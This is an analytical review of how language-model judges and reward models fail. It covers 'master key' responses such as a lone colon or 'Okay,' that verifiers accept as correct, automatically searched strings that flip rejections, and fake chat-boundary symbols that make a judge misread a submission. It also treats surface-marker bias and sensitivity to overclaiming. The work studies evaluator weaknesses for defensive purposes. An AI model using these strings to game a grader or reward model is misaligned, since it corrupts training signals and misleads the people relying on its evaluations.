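The researchers conclude only that the effect depends on the model and the subject, but these figures fit self-solving well. Once the judges have room to work, all four accept master keys most often on the easiest problems, less often on MATH and least often on AIME. LLaMA3-8B's rate on AIME falls from 82.0% to 7.9%, as one would expect if it now attempts the problems and gets wrong answers that don't match the reference. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B accepts only 12.8% of master keys until it has space to solve the problem, and then it accepts 87.6%.

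This suggests that the same judge can make both forms of wrong comparison. LLaMA3-8B can hardly have been solving competition problems when it gave one-word verdicts, so those verdicts better fit a plausibility check, or a tendency to say YES when nothing looks wrong. When it wrote out its reasoning, its verdicts looked like those of a judge that solves the problem itself.

This pattern is still only indirect evidence, because harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, which gives the judge more chances to detect that the solution is missing. A better test would check whether a judge accepts a master key on the same problems it can solve when asked directly. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

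Reasoning helped most judges on the two general sets. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on Multi-subject RLVR and from 62.3% to 34.5% on NaturalReasoning. Only Qwen2.5-7B got worse on both.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

An experiment without master keys provides independent evidence that judges bring their own answers into the comparison. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told thirteen judges to grade by the reference supplied. For example, the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper might name someone who never played football. For each question, the judge graded one response that agreed with the supplied reference and one that didn't.

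A judge that only compared the response with the reference would do equally well with true and false references. On science questions with a randomly swapped reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 92.7% to 35.1%. The most common error was rejecting a response that plainly matched the false reference.

Lee and colleagues also took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answers as the references. The accuracy gap nearly vanished. So the judges could follow the grading instructions, and their errors came from references that conflicted with their own answers. The gap was larger when the false reference was a famous person, and smaller when the question was about facts that change quickly, where a model is likely to be less confident.

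Self-solving explains the most common error. The judge's own answer conflicts with the false reference, so it rejects the response without properly checking it. But self-solving can't explain all the errors. Half of the pairings in the experiment called for acceptance and half for rejection, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Qwen2.5-72B scored 35.1%, so it must also have accepted at least about 30% of the responses that contradicted the reference, presumably because it compared them with its own knowledge and ignored the reference. A judge that compared a response containing only a colon with its own knowledge would reject it, so this doesn't explain why judges accept such responses.

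The experiment confirms one part of the hypothesis, that a judge can use its own answer in place of one of the texts it is supposed to compare. It doesn't show that the judge replaces the response this way when the response is empty. A direct test would pair a response containing only a colon with a false reference. If the judge is solving the problem itself, it should accept the colon much less often than when the reference is true.

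Written reasoning had mixed effects here as well. It widened GPT-4o's accuracy gap on randomly swapped science questions from 48.7 points to 66.2, but narrowed it from 22.0 to 17.8 when the false reference was a plausible one. Newer and more deliberate models did far better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost at most 13.8, against 49.3 for the ordinary version. If self-solving causes the master-key errors, judges like these should be harder to fool with a colon. There seem to be no published measurements of the ten master keys on GPT-5 or on any commercial judge released since. (Gros and Gleave's attacks on GPT-5.4 used other texts.)

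### How far does the weakness extend?

Ten hand-picked responses can't show how many others would work. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025; accepted at NeurIPS 2026) uses an automatic search to find more. The search collects short, natural-looking texts from a judge model's likely continuations and keeps those that turn a rejection into an acceptance. It was run on 24 combinations of six open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and four of the five question sets.

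In 22 of the 24, for more than 90% of the prompts, at least one string in a large collection fooled the judge. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the collection held 936 strings, which together fooled the judge on 99.85% of the prompts. The most widely effective string alone fooled it on 32.7%, and the top seventy together on 71.0%. Across all the strings and judges, the median for a single string was 30.3%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, therefore treats the headline result as an upper bound.

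Li and colleagues also tried the original ten master keys, counting them in the same way. On GSM8K, each of the six judges accepted at least one of the ten on more than 92% of the problems. On the other three sets, the average across the judges was between 54% and 72%. These results extend the original finding to several newer open models, including two Qwen3 models from 2025. They also don't support the idea that size explains the errors, since Qwen3-4B was about as easy to fool as Qwen3-30B.

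Results for specialised judges are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues found that "Thought process:" fooled General-Verifier on 87.0% of the AIME problems, and that a blank space fooled another specialised judge, Omni-Judge, on 49.4% of the MATH problems. Li and colleagues report that the same ten keys almost never fooled either judge, but don't explain the difference. The two teams may have used different prompts or ways of extracting the verdict, and either could greatly affect the result when the response is almost empty.

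### What happens when the response does state an answer

In those tests, the string was the entire response. Li and colleagues also tested responses that stated a wrong answer in a sentence, such as "Therefore, 17", and then added a string. Success rates dropped sharply, even though an attack on a prompt still counted as successful if any string worked. Llama-3.2-3B accepted 27.5% of these responses, Qwen3-30B 23.0%, Gemma-3-4B 8.0% and Qwen2.5-7B 3.5%. The Llama-based Omni-Judge was the exception, at 58.1%. Without an added string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers.

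This fits the idea of a fallback. Most judges graded almost properly once the response stated an answer, so they do check an answer when there is one. If the strings had pushed the verdict towards YES whatever else was in the response, they should have worked nearly as well after a wrong answer.

The fallback also appears in what judges write. When Li and colleagues gave General-Verifier truncated responses that contained no answer, it supplied the answer in its written rationale and then approved the response. In another case, a judge approved a page of repeated nonsense about a problem whose reference answer was 120, and wrote that "THE NUMBER IS 120". These cases are the most direct evidence that a judge can supply an answer missing from the response, but they don't show where the answer came from. The judge could have solved the problem or copied the answer from the reference a few lines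 away.

A tendency to complete unfinished text might also explain a result from Huang and colleagues, described in Gupta and Joshi's review. Simple patterns fooled text-generating judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges that only output a score held up well. But the two kinds of judge also differ in their training, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Different causes in different judges

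To find out which features made the strings work, Li and colleagues removed every string that contained a special symbol, a marker of who is speaking in a chat, or a word such as "answer", "assistant" or "yes". They then measured again how often the remaining strings, originally found on models from other families, fooled three judges.

| Judge | All strings | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 1.4% |
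| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Almost all of Omni-Judge's errors disappeared. Chat models use special symbols to tell where one speaker stops and another begins, so a response containing them can make it look as if the submission has ended and the judge's own reply has started. The judge then misreads the submission, which is also the best explanation for the null model's success against GPT-4. Misreading would also explain Omni-Judge's high error rate when the strings followed a wrong answer, since a false boundary can work whatever comes before it.

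Qwen3-30B hardly improved. It accepted "Okay," as a solution to 87% of GSM8K problems, 85% of MATH, 65% of AIME and 50% of Multi-subject RLVR. In the same tests, it accepted at least 99.9% of correct answers and no more than 2% of wrong ones. "Okay," does not resemble a boundary between texts or a claim to be right. Removing special symbols from the responses before judging did not help either, as the rate was 96% without this step and 97% with it.

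For Qwen3-30B, wrong comparison is the more plausible diagnosis. The word contains no answer, and the judge reliably rejects ordinary wrong answers and errs less often on the competition problems than on the easier maths. But Li and colleagues did not repeat the test without the question, so the evidence is weaker than for Qwen2.5-72B.

The researchers looked inside three models, which answer "Yes" or "No" depending on which word gets the higher internal score. Successful strings tended to move the model's internal state in the direction that favours "Yes". But the researchers examined only successful strings, which by definition had raised "Yes" above "No". As they acknowledge, this result describes the errors without explaining what caused them, and it would look much the same whether the judge had solved the problem itself, checked the plausibility of the reference or misread the prompt.

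## Do surface markers move judges' scores on ordinary answers?

Surface markers do move judges' scores, but in recent tests the ones that ordinary answers contain, such as length and tone, have mostly had small effects. Notes about the answer, such as one saying that earlier reviewers disliked it, change scores more. This is evidence of bias in several judges, but much weaker evidence that their standard consists of surface markers, because a judge can correctly check whether an answer fulfils the task and still take off a point for a stray note.

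### Changing the surface and keeping the content

Comparing the scores of long and short answers is a poor test of surface scoring. A longer answer often contains more useful material, so it may deserve its higher score. A better test takes one answer, changes only its surface, and gives the judge both versions. If $T$ is an edit that leaves the content alone, its effect on the score is

$$\Delta = J(x, T(y)) - J(x, y)$$

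If a judge scores only content, $\Delta$ should average zero over many answers. Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind by showing GPT-4 padded lists.

It is hard to change an answer's surface markers without also changing its content. Adding a sentence may add some explanation, and cutting words may remove a reasoning step. Researchers therefore need people to check that the two versions are equally good.

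In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this design on 4,500 answers, 500 from each of nine benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to biomedical research. They edited every answer in seven ways, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version. Seven judges from 2024 and 2025 then scored the originals and the 63,000 edited answers from 1 to 10.

One question asks where a man is if he is lying on moss and looking up at trees. The original answer explains in three sentences that he is in a forest. In the version with an unfavourable tone, the moss is "wretched" and the forest "miserable", but the answer is still a forest. The table shows how each kind of edit changed the average score that Llama-3.1-8B gave, which was 5.84 for the original answers.

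| What changes | Favourable version | Effect | Unfavourable version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |
| Citations | An academic reference | +0.02 | Marks and a note saying that sources are missing | −0.79 |
| Stated source | "GPT-4" | +0.01 | "GPT-2" | −0.38 |
| Reviewers' opinion | A note that most liked it | −0.46 | A note that most disliked it | −1.56 |
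| Claimed editing | A note that it was carefully revised | +0.77 | A note that nobody reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Author's identity | "LGBTQ+ advocate" | −0.19 | "Known extremist" | −0.94 |

Unfavourable edits lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable edits raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, even excluding the two favourable notes that lowered Llama's scores.

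These figures come from a prompt that told the judge to be very strict. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1 only to be fair, the unfavourable edits lowered its scores by 0.75 points, about twice as much as under the strict prompt.

Only the first three rows involve features that often differ between ordinary answers. A longer text, a scholarly tone or an academic reference raised scores by at most 0.17 points, and an angry tone lowered them by almost nothing. Shortening the answer lowered them more, by 0.60 points. The experiment didn't include layout edits, so it can't show whether headings and bullet points raise scores.

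### Is a note about the answer a surface marker?

Notes changed scores the most, but they differ in kind from length or tone. A note that most reviewers disliked an answer is evidence of its quality, and a sensible judge might take that into account.

Xu and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking graduate students to compare originals with edited versions, using 250 pairs for each of six kinds of edit. On a five-point scale where 3 means equally good, every average rating fell between 2.94 and 3.04. The researchers conclude that the notes moved the judges' scores more than was warranted.

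This is a good check for the rewrites that changed length and tone, because the students could see whether each rewrite kept the content. It is less convincing for the notes, because the students compared two versions and could see that the answer was the same in both, while the judge was given only one. A fairer test would ask people to score single answers, some with the note and some without.

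Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score whether the note said reviewers liked or disliked the answer, so it also wasn't simply following what the notes said. If the two effects just add up, including a reviewers' note lowered the score by about 1.0 point, and the note's message shifted it by about 0.55 in either direction. A penalty for including the note is fairly easy to defend, since statistics about reviewers don't belong in an answer about moss. Claude Haiku 5.5 seemed to react similarly when Subramanian attached a note saying that an answer had passed a check. The 0.77-point gain for claiming careful revision is harder to defend.

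Another problem with the set-up is that the paper formally defines the judge as taking both the question and the answer, but the printed prompts have a place only for the answer. If the judges never saw the questions, they couldn't check whether an answer did what was asked, and were more likely to rely on other features of the text. The same edits might then matter less in normal use, where the judge sees the question.

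### How much of the score is this?

The average changes can be turned into a share of the differences between scores. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of the scores. If half the answers in a pool carry a marker and half don't, the marker accounts for roughly this share of the variance:

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4}$$

For the unfavourable edits, $d$ ranges from −0.35 for GPT-4.1 to −0.65 for Qwen3-14B, which gives a share between 3% and 10%. For the favourable edits, the share is below 1% for every judge.

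The spread of Llama-3.1-8B's scores is about 1.5 points. Applying the same formula to single edits, the unfavourable reviewers' note accounts for roughly 21% of the variance, shortening for roughly 4% and lengthening for roughly 0.3%. But the 21% applies to a pool in which half the answers include the note. Ordinary answers almost never include reviewers' statistics, so in normal use the note explains almost none of the variance.

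These shares are for one edit at a time. An answer can be short, plain and informal at once, and this experiment did not measure the combined effect. The differences in length were also small. The longer version of the moss answer is less than twice as long as the original, while real answers to the same question can differ far more.

### An audit that found almost no effect of length

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found even smaller effects of length. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To measure verbosity bias, they showed the judges pairs of existing MT-Bench answers in both orders and correlated the difference in length with the verdict.

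The correlation between length and verdicts was between 0.0004 and 0.0103, and it was below 0.005 for 17 of the 21 judges. GPT-4o-mini had the largest correlation, which when squared means that length accounted for about 0.01% of the variance in its verdicts. The order of the answers mattered far more. For Qwen3-8B, the worst case, the win rate for one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

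Norman and colleagues contrast this with studies from around 2023, which attributed 20% to 40% of the variance to length and style. They suggest that the problem has shrunk over two generations of models, but warn against generalising because they used a single pairwise prompt and switched off or restricted the reasoning of models that normally reason before answering.

The audit is good evidence that these judges don't pick the longer answer as a rule. It is weaker evidence that length has no effect, because it didn't hold content fixed. If longer answers on MT-Bench are slightly better on average, a fair judge should show a positive correlation between length and preference. A correlation of zero could then mean that the judge slightly penalises length. Checking this would require the same correlation for human verdicts.

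The figures are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, twice the largest value in the audit. This may be luck, since the judges all saw the same pairs and their errors are therefore linked. There may also be a mistake in how the two orders were combined. If the software reversed the verdicts but not the length differences, any real effect would cancel out. The calculation should be checked before anyone treats the problem as solved.

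Still, both studies suggest that longer answers gain little. In the edit study, making an answer somewhat longer raised its score from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more easily swayed judges, by 0.16 points out of 10. In the audit, length hardly predicted the verdicts. The exception is the penalty for shortening an answer, which neither study tested on the newest judges.

### How much of a verdict do the stated criteria explain?

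Surface markers might also hide in the part of a verdict that the official criteria don't explain. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how large that part is on Arena-Hard-Auto. They had four judges compare pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict in the same reply. The researchers then tried to predict the overall verdict $o$ from the five separate scores $f_1$ to $f_5$:

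$$o = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

Each $\beta_j$ is the weight of one criterion, and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. Their measure, schematic adherence, is the share of the variance in the verdicts that the formula explains. They also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever did better.

| Judge | Variance the five criteria leave unexplained |
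|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The average is about 55%, but this is not the share that surface markers explain. Style is one of the five criteria, so a judge that considered only style could have perfect schematic adherence. Adherence could also be low for a judge that considered only correctness but scored it erratically.

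Some of the unexplained variance may be legitimate, because the prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question. Safety might decide the verdict on a medical question and be irrelevant to a programming one, but the formula uses the same weights for every question. The software also recorded a tie whenever it couldn't read a verdict, which adds noise.

Once the benchmark turned GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into a ranking of models, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues regard this as a fault of the rating method, which makes uncertain judgments look stable. One would also expect this result if much of the unexplained variance in individual verdicts were random from question to question and averaged out. A consistent preference for some marker outside the rubric would be less likely to average out, unless the marker correlated with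 one of the five criteria.

The study also found correlations above 0.93 between the scores for most pairs of criteria, so an answer that did well on style nearly always did well on correctness too. A polished style may raise the judge's estimate of correctness, or a correct answer may get generous marks for style. Telling these explanations apart would require edits that change an answer's style but not its correctness, or the reverse. Conciseness was the one criterion the judges scored separately, but it had little influence on their overall verdicts.

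### Looking for the bias inside the model

Xu and colleagues also studied the internal states of three judges that are open to inspection, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, its state at a given point in the text is a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of them at each point, which together specify a location in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The step from one location to another is a direction in that space.

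The researchers recorded the activations just before the judge scored the original answer and the edited one, then subtracted the original's activations from the edited answer's. The differences had a fairly simple structure, with five directions accounting for at least 83% of the variation for each of five kinds of edit examined in Llama. The directions for the same edit were partly alike across models, with a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 0 is unrelated and 1 is identical.

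A direction that goes with lower scores might be only a by-product of whatever lowers them. To test this, the researchers changed the activations directly, a technique called steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activations at one layer, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The remaining layers run as usual on the altered activations $h'$. The text doesn't change, so any change in the score must come from the push.

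They tried this in Llama-3.1-8B on unedited answers. As controls, they used random directions and directions from a different kind of edit, all at the same strength. The table shows how many points the scores moved.

| Unfavourable edit | Editing the text | Steering along its own direction | Along another edit's direction | Along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
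| Reviewers' opinion | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Claimed editing | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Steering in random directions had little effect, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to lower the scores. Steering moved the scores about twice as far as the real text edits did, but this is weak evidence of the size of the bias. The researchers chose the strongest steering that kept the output valid and disturbed the order of the scores no more than the text edits had.

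Steering in the opposite direction should undo the effect of an edit. For three kinds of edit, it closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the edited and original scores. On answers that weren't used to find the direction, it closed 45% to 54%. Having a language model rewrite the answer in neutral terms closed at most 15%.

The experiment shows that pushing along these directions is enough to change the score. As the researchers say, it doesn't show that a note in the text normally lowers the score this way.

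They found the directions using only answers whose score had changed by at least two points, so each direction may partly represent "give a lower score" and only partly the note itself. The control also suggests this. Pushing along a different edit's direction moved the scores nearly as far as the real edit did, so the directions for different edits must have something in common.

That shared part could be the judge's general estimate of quality. If so, a hostile note lowers the score by lowering that estimate, and the judge is still applying one standard to misleading evidence. If the shared part is separate from the estimate, the judge has something more like a fixed penalty for certain markers. A useful control would be to find the direction that distinguishes good answers from bad ones and steer along it. Xu and colleagues report that the main axes of variation in the activations don't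 separate edited from unedited answers, and they take this as evidence against a generic "low quality" direction. But they didn't try to find such a direction.

### Predicting when the judge will fail

The same directions can help predict whether an edit will lower an answer's score. The usual measure of such a prediction is AUC, the probability that the predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen answer whose score fell than to a randomly chosen answer whose score didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

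A simple predictor that measured how far Llama's activations lay along these directions had an AUC of 0.87 on new questions from the benchmarks used to build it, and 0.82 on three benchmarks not used to build it. GPT-4o-mini, which read the answers and guessed which would lose marks, had an AUC of 0.62 on those three.

This comparison favours the activations, because the simple predictor had learned from thousands of examples and GPT-4o-mini had none. A text classifier with the same training might have done much better than GPT-4o-mini. The predictor was also tested on new benchmarks with the same seven kinds of edit it had learned from. Reviewers' notes lowered scores by 1.56 points on average and an angry tone by only 0.07, so the predictor could do fairly well just by recognising the edit. The result shows that Llama reacts to these edits in a similar way on new subjects. It is unknown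 whether the predictor would also catch failures on unedited answers.

### A bias added to a sound standard

A simple model of a judge's score has one part for task fulfilment, $F$, and one for surface markers, $S$:

$$v = a\,F(x, y) + b\,S(y) + \text{noise}$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ measure how much each part counts. If the standard is sound but biased, $a$ is large and $b$ is smaller, whereas if the standard is made of surface markers, $a$ is roughly zero.

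Edits that leave the content alone change only $S$, so they measure $b$ but not $a$. Suppose one judge gives a correct answer 8 and a wrong answer 3, while another gives both of them 6. If a hostile note lowers either judge's score by 1.5 points, the edit test gives the same result for both judges. But the first judge still scores the correct answer higher when the note is added to it, 6.5 to 3, while the second gives the two answers the same score even without the note. Measuring $a$ requires changing whether the answer does what the task requires.

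The audit offers indirect evidence about $a$, because its labels on JudgeBench depend on objective correctness instead of taste. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with those labels at a kappa of 0.875 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.841. Surface markers alone could hardly produce such agreement unless they happen to predict which answers in that set are correct. Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.283 and GPT-4o 0.309, even though both did about as well as the newer judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. These low figures are equally consistent with a standard that leans heavily on appearance and with a judge that tries to check the answers but finds the problems too hard.

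The model is too simple because a marker can affect some answers' scores more than others. If a marker always lowered scores by the same number of points, adding it to every answer would leave their ranking almost unchanged. When Xu and colleagues added the unfavourable reviewers' note, the rank correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's old and new scores was only 0.51. The note lowered scores by 1.21 points on school arithmetic and 2.46 on common-sense questions. So for this small judge, the note did more than subtract a fixed penalty, and on some answers it may have partly replaced the judge's own assessment. Shortening the answers changed the ranking less, with a correlation of 0.72.

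Markers that ordinary answers contain are most likely to do harm when two answers are close in quality. An advantage of 0.16 points won't often make up a five-point deficit for a wrong answer, but it can decide a close comparison, and many leaderboard comparisons are close.

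## Do judges notice when an answer stops doing what was asked?

The best recent judges usually notice, though less reliably than people do, while small judges and most reward models miss many such failures.

### A judge that always says yes

A judge that answers YES to every response would pass any test of surface edits, but it would also accept "Canberra" as the capital of Austria.

Chen and colleagues, who require a verdict to survive edits that leave the construct alone and to change under edits that alter it, measure each requirement as a probability. The first is invariance, $S$, and the second is construct sensitivity, $R$. For a response $y$ to an instruction $x$, and an edit $T$,

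$$S = \Pr[J(x, T(y)) = J(x, y)] \quad \text{when } T \text{ preserves the construct}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x, T(y)) \neq J(x, y)] \quad \text{when } T \text{ changes the construct}$$

(This $S$ is a probability, not the surface-marker term $S(y)$ in the earlier formula.)

Whether an edit preserves the construct depends on the grading criterion. Making an answer more formal is a surface edit if the judge is grading accuracy, but not if it is grading tone. Replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph may change nothing relevant to the criterion, so the size of an edit doesn't determine whether it preserves the construct.

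The table shows four imaginary judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. The harmonic mean, $2SR/(S+R)$, is an average that stays low if either $S$ or $R$ is low.

| Judge | $S$ | $R$ | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Changes its verdict at every edit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

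The second judge is only a thought experiment, because a real judge can't detect that somebody has edited the text. But it shows the problem with a single score. Any formula that treats $S$ and $R$ alike must give the first two judges the same score, although they have opposite faults. Unequal weights give them different scores, but only by penalising one fault less than the other. If $S$ counts for 70% of an average, for example, the judge that always outputs yes scores 0.7.

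Chen and colleagues go further and argue that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one. That is too strong, since the harmonic mean gives 0 to both broken judges and 1 to the ideal one. But the harmonic mean can't show which fault a judge has.

$R$ is also meaningless without $S$. The coin-tossing judge has an $R$ of 0.5, which is higher than the $R$ of six of the seven real judges in the experiment below. And when a judge gives graded scores, researchers can raise one number and lower the other by moving the cut-off between verdicts. Chen and colleagues therefore asked every judge for a graded score, chose the cut-offs themselves, and compared the judges only where $S$ was at least 0.90.

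### What seven judges missed

Their experiment, released as a preprint in August 2026, was about overclaiming, which is when a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Like task fulfilment, overclaiming is a relation between two texts.

One example in the instructions to annotators changes "results suggest M may reduce noise", where M is some method, to "M reduces noise". The new sentence is shorter and clearer, but it asserts an effect that the evidence only suggested. A judge that accepted the original as well supported should not accept the new version.

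On average, the judges changed their verdict for only 21.0% of the edits that removed a hedge like this, compared with 8.4% of the edits that merely reordered the clauses.

One language model wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people then labelled all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues kept the edits that a majority confirmed had the intended effect, which left 246 that changed the claim and 96 that didn't.

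| Judge | $S$ | $R$ | $R$, broader claims | $R$, stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
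| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

The researchers picked cut-offs that kept the average $S$ above 0.90, so only the low $R$ at those cut-offs is a finding. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more than two in five of the changed claims.

Still, unlike the judge that always says yes, these judges do respond to overclaiming, though weakly. A judge that reacted equally often to both kinds of edit would have an $R$ of $1 - S$, or 0.055 on average. The actual average $R$ is nearly six times that.

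The judges were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become stronger. They changed their verdict on 44.5% of the edits that broadened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", and on 23.5% of those that added an intensifier such as "substantially". All seven judges showed this gap, though for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003. The reason for it remains unclear, because another way of grouping the edits, which the researchers tried afterwards, explains the differences at least as well.

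### Missing a change or dismissing it

A low $R$ could mean that a judge doesn't detect the change, or that it detects the change but doesn't treat it as important. An accident in building the test set suggests that the second happens at least sometimes. In an early version of the set, a language model had to confirm that each edit had made the claim stronger. It rejected all 12 valid edits of this kind, each time with a note that acknowledged the change but denied that it mattered.

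That model wasn't one of the seven judges and had a different task, so this is only a hint. But if the judges behave the same way, their standard for overclaiming is looser than people's, which is closer to having a different concept than to reading carelessly. The cut-offs may also hide small changes in the judges' assessments. GLM-4.7 Flash used its scale so coarsely that it had only two usable cut-offs, and a small change might not have altered its verdict.

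The comparison with people is also slightly unfair, because the annotators saw both versions side by side, whereas $R$ is defined by separate verdicts on each version.

$S$ is also limited, because it covers only formatting, formality and clause order. The researchers had planned to include two edits that made sentences longer, but the annotators couldn't agree on whether these left the claim unchanged. Many of the first padded sentences contained phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim that wasn't in the evidence. The $S$ values therefore don't show that these judges ignore length.

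The biggest limit is that the preprint tested overclaiming rather than task fulfilment. A judge that overlooks a missing "may" might easily notice an answer to the wrong question. The judges were also mostly small or cheap models, and none was its developer's strongest model. Parts of the preprint are unfinished. The abstract reports a result about prompts that ask for accuracy, but the body marks that experiment as not measured. Chen and colleagues also predict that a majority vote over several verdicts will raise $S$ without raising $R$, but they haven't yet tested this.

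### Taking away the question, or swapping it

A more direct way to test whether a judge checks the answer against the question is to change the question and keep the answer fixed. If the score depends only on the answer, it will stay the same.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested small reward models that score solutions to maths problems without a reference answer. They had a language model write 32 solutions to each problem, then measured how much the scores changed when they altered the input. Deleting the problem changed the scores least. Pairing each solution with a different problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones generally changed them most, especially on grade-school arithmetic. Deleting everything in the solution except the final answer also had a large effect.

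The paper concludes that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume. Its results only partly support this. Changing the numbers in a problem makes the old solution wrong, and it changed the scores a lot, as it should. The scores would have stayed the same if they ignored the problem.

A second experiment measured how useful the scores remained. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers checked how often the one the reward model scored highest was correct. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over four sets of maths problems.

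| Reward model | One solution, nothing to pick from | Picking with the right problem | With no problem | With a different problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on final outcomes, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on single steps, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The two Llama reward models kept about 70% and 77% of the improvement they had brought when they weren't shown the problem. When they were shown the wrong problem, they lost all of it and did slightly worse than making no selection at all.

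An ideal judge would do roughly the same. When none of the solutions answers the given problem, they all deserve the lowest score, and the choice among them is arbitrary. So the Llama reward models do seem to check whether a solution answers the problem when there is a problem to check against. The Skywork model's result is harder to interpret, because picking from 16 solutions improved accuracy by only about two points to begin with.

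It's also unclear whether a judge should change its score when the problem is missing. Task fulfilment isn't defined without a task. A sensible person would reconstruct the problem from the solution, which often restates the quantities given in the problem, and then check the working.

The experiment does show how well a judge can estimate whether an answer solves a given problem by reading only the answer. All the candidates were attempts at the same problem, so most of the differences between good and bad ones were probably mistakes in the working, such as arithmetic slips. A judge could find these without reading the problem. On ordinary outputs, then, a judge that checks only the working will often agree with one that checks the working against the problem, but the two will disagree when an answer is a sound solution to a different problem.

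(Deleting the question stopped most of the master-key errors on maths problems, but those judges had a reference answer to compare with, and the responses had no working to check.)

The study covers only maths and only four reward models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It does not show whether larger reward models rely as heavily on the working, or do so on open-ended questions.

### A polished answer to a different instruction

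*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers that tests the case where the two kinds of judge should disagree. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. One hundred pairs are cleaned-up examples from existing datasets, and their answers differ in ordinary ways. In the other 319, the adversarial pairs, the answer that doesn't follow the instruction usually looks better.

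The largest group of adversarial pairs relies on neighbouring instructions. Suppose the instruction asks for three Spanish rivers. A weak model lists three rivers clumsily, while a stronger source gives a good answer to a similar instruction about three Spanish cities. The judge sees only the instruction about rivers and has to choose between the two answers.

Experts who labelled a sample of 60 adversarial pairs agreed on 95% of them. The table shows how often, in percent, some judges from 2023 picked the right answer. Guessing would give 50%.

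| Judge | Ordinary pairs | All adversarial pairs | Neighbouring instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 73.1 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4, with rules that put the instruction first | 95.5 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4, best prompt on average | 96.0 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 70.0 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| Reward model trained on language models' preferences | 68.0 | 31.1 | 17.9 |

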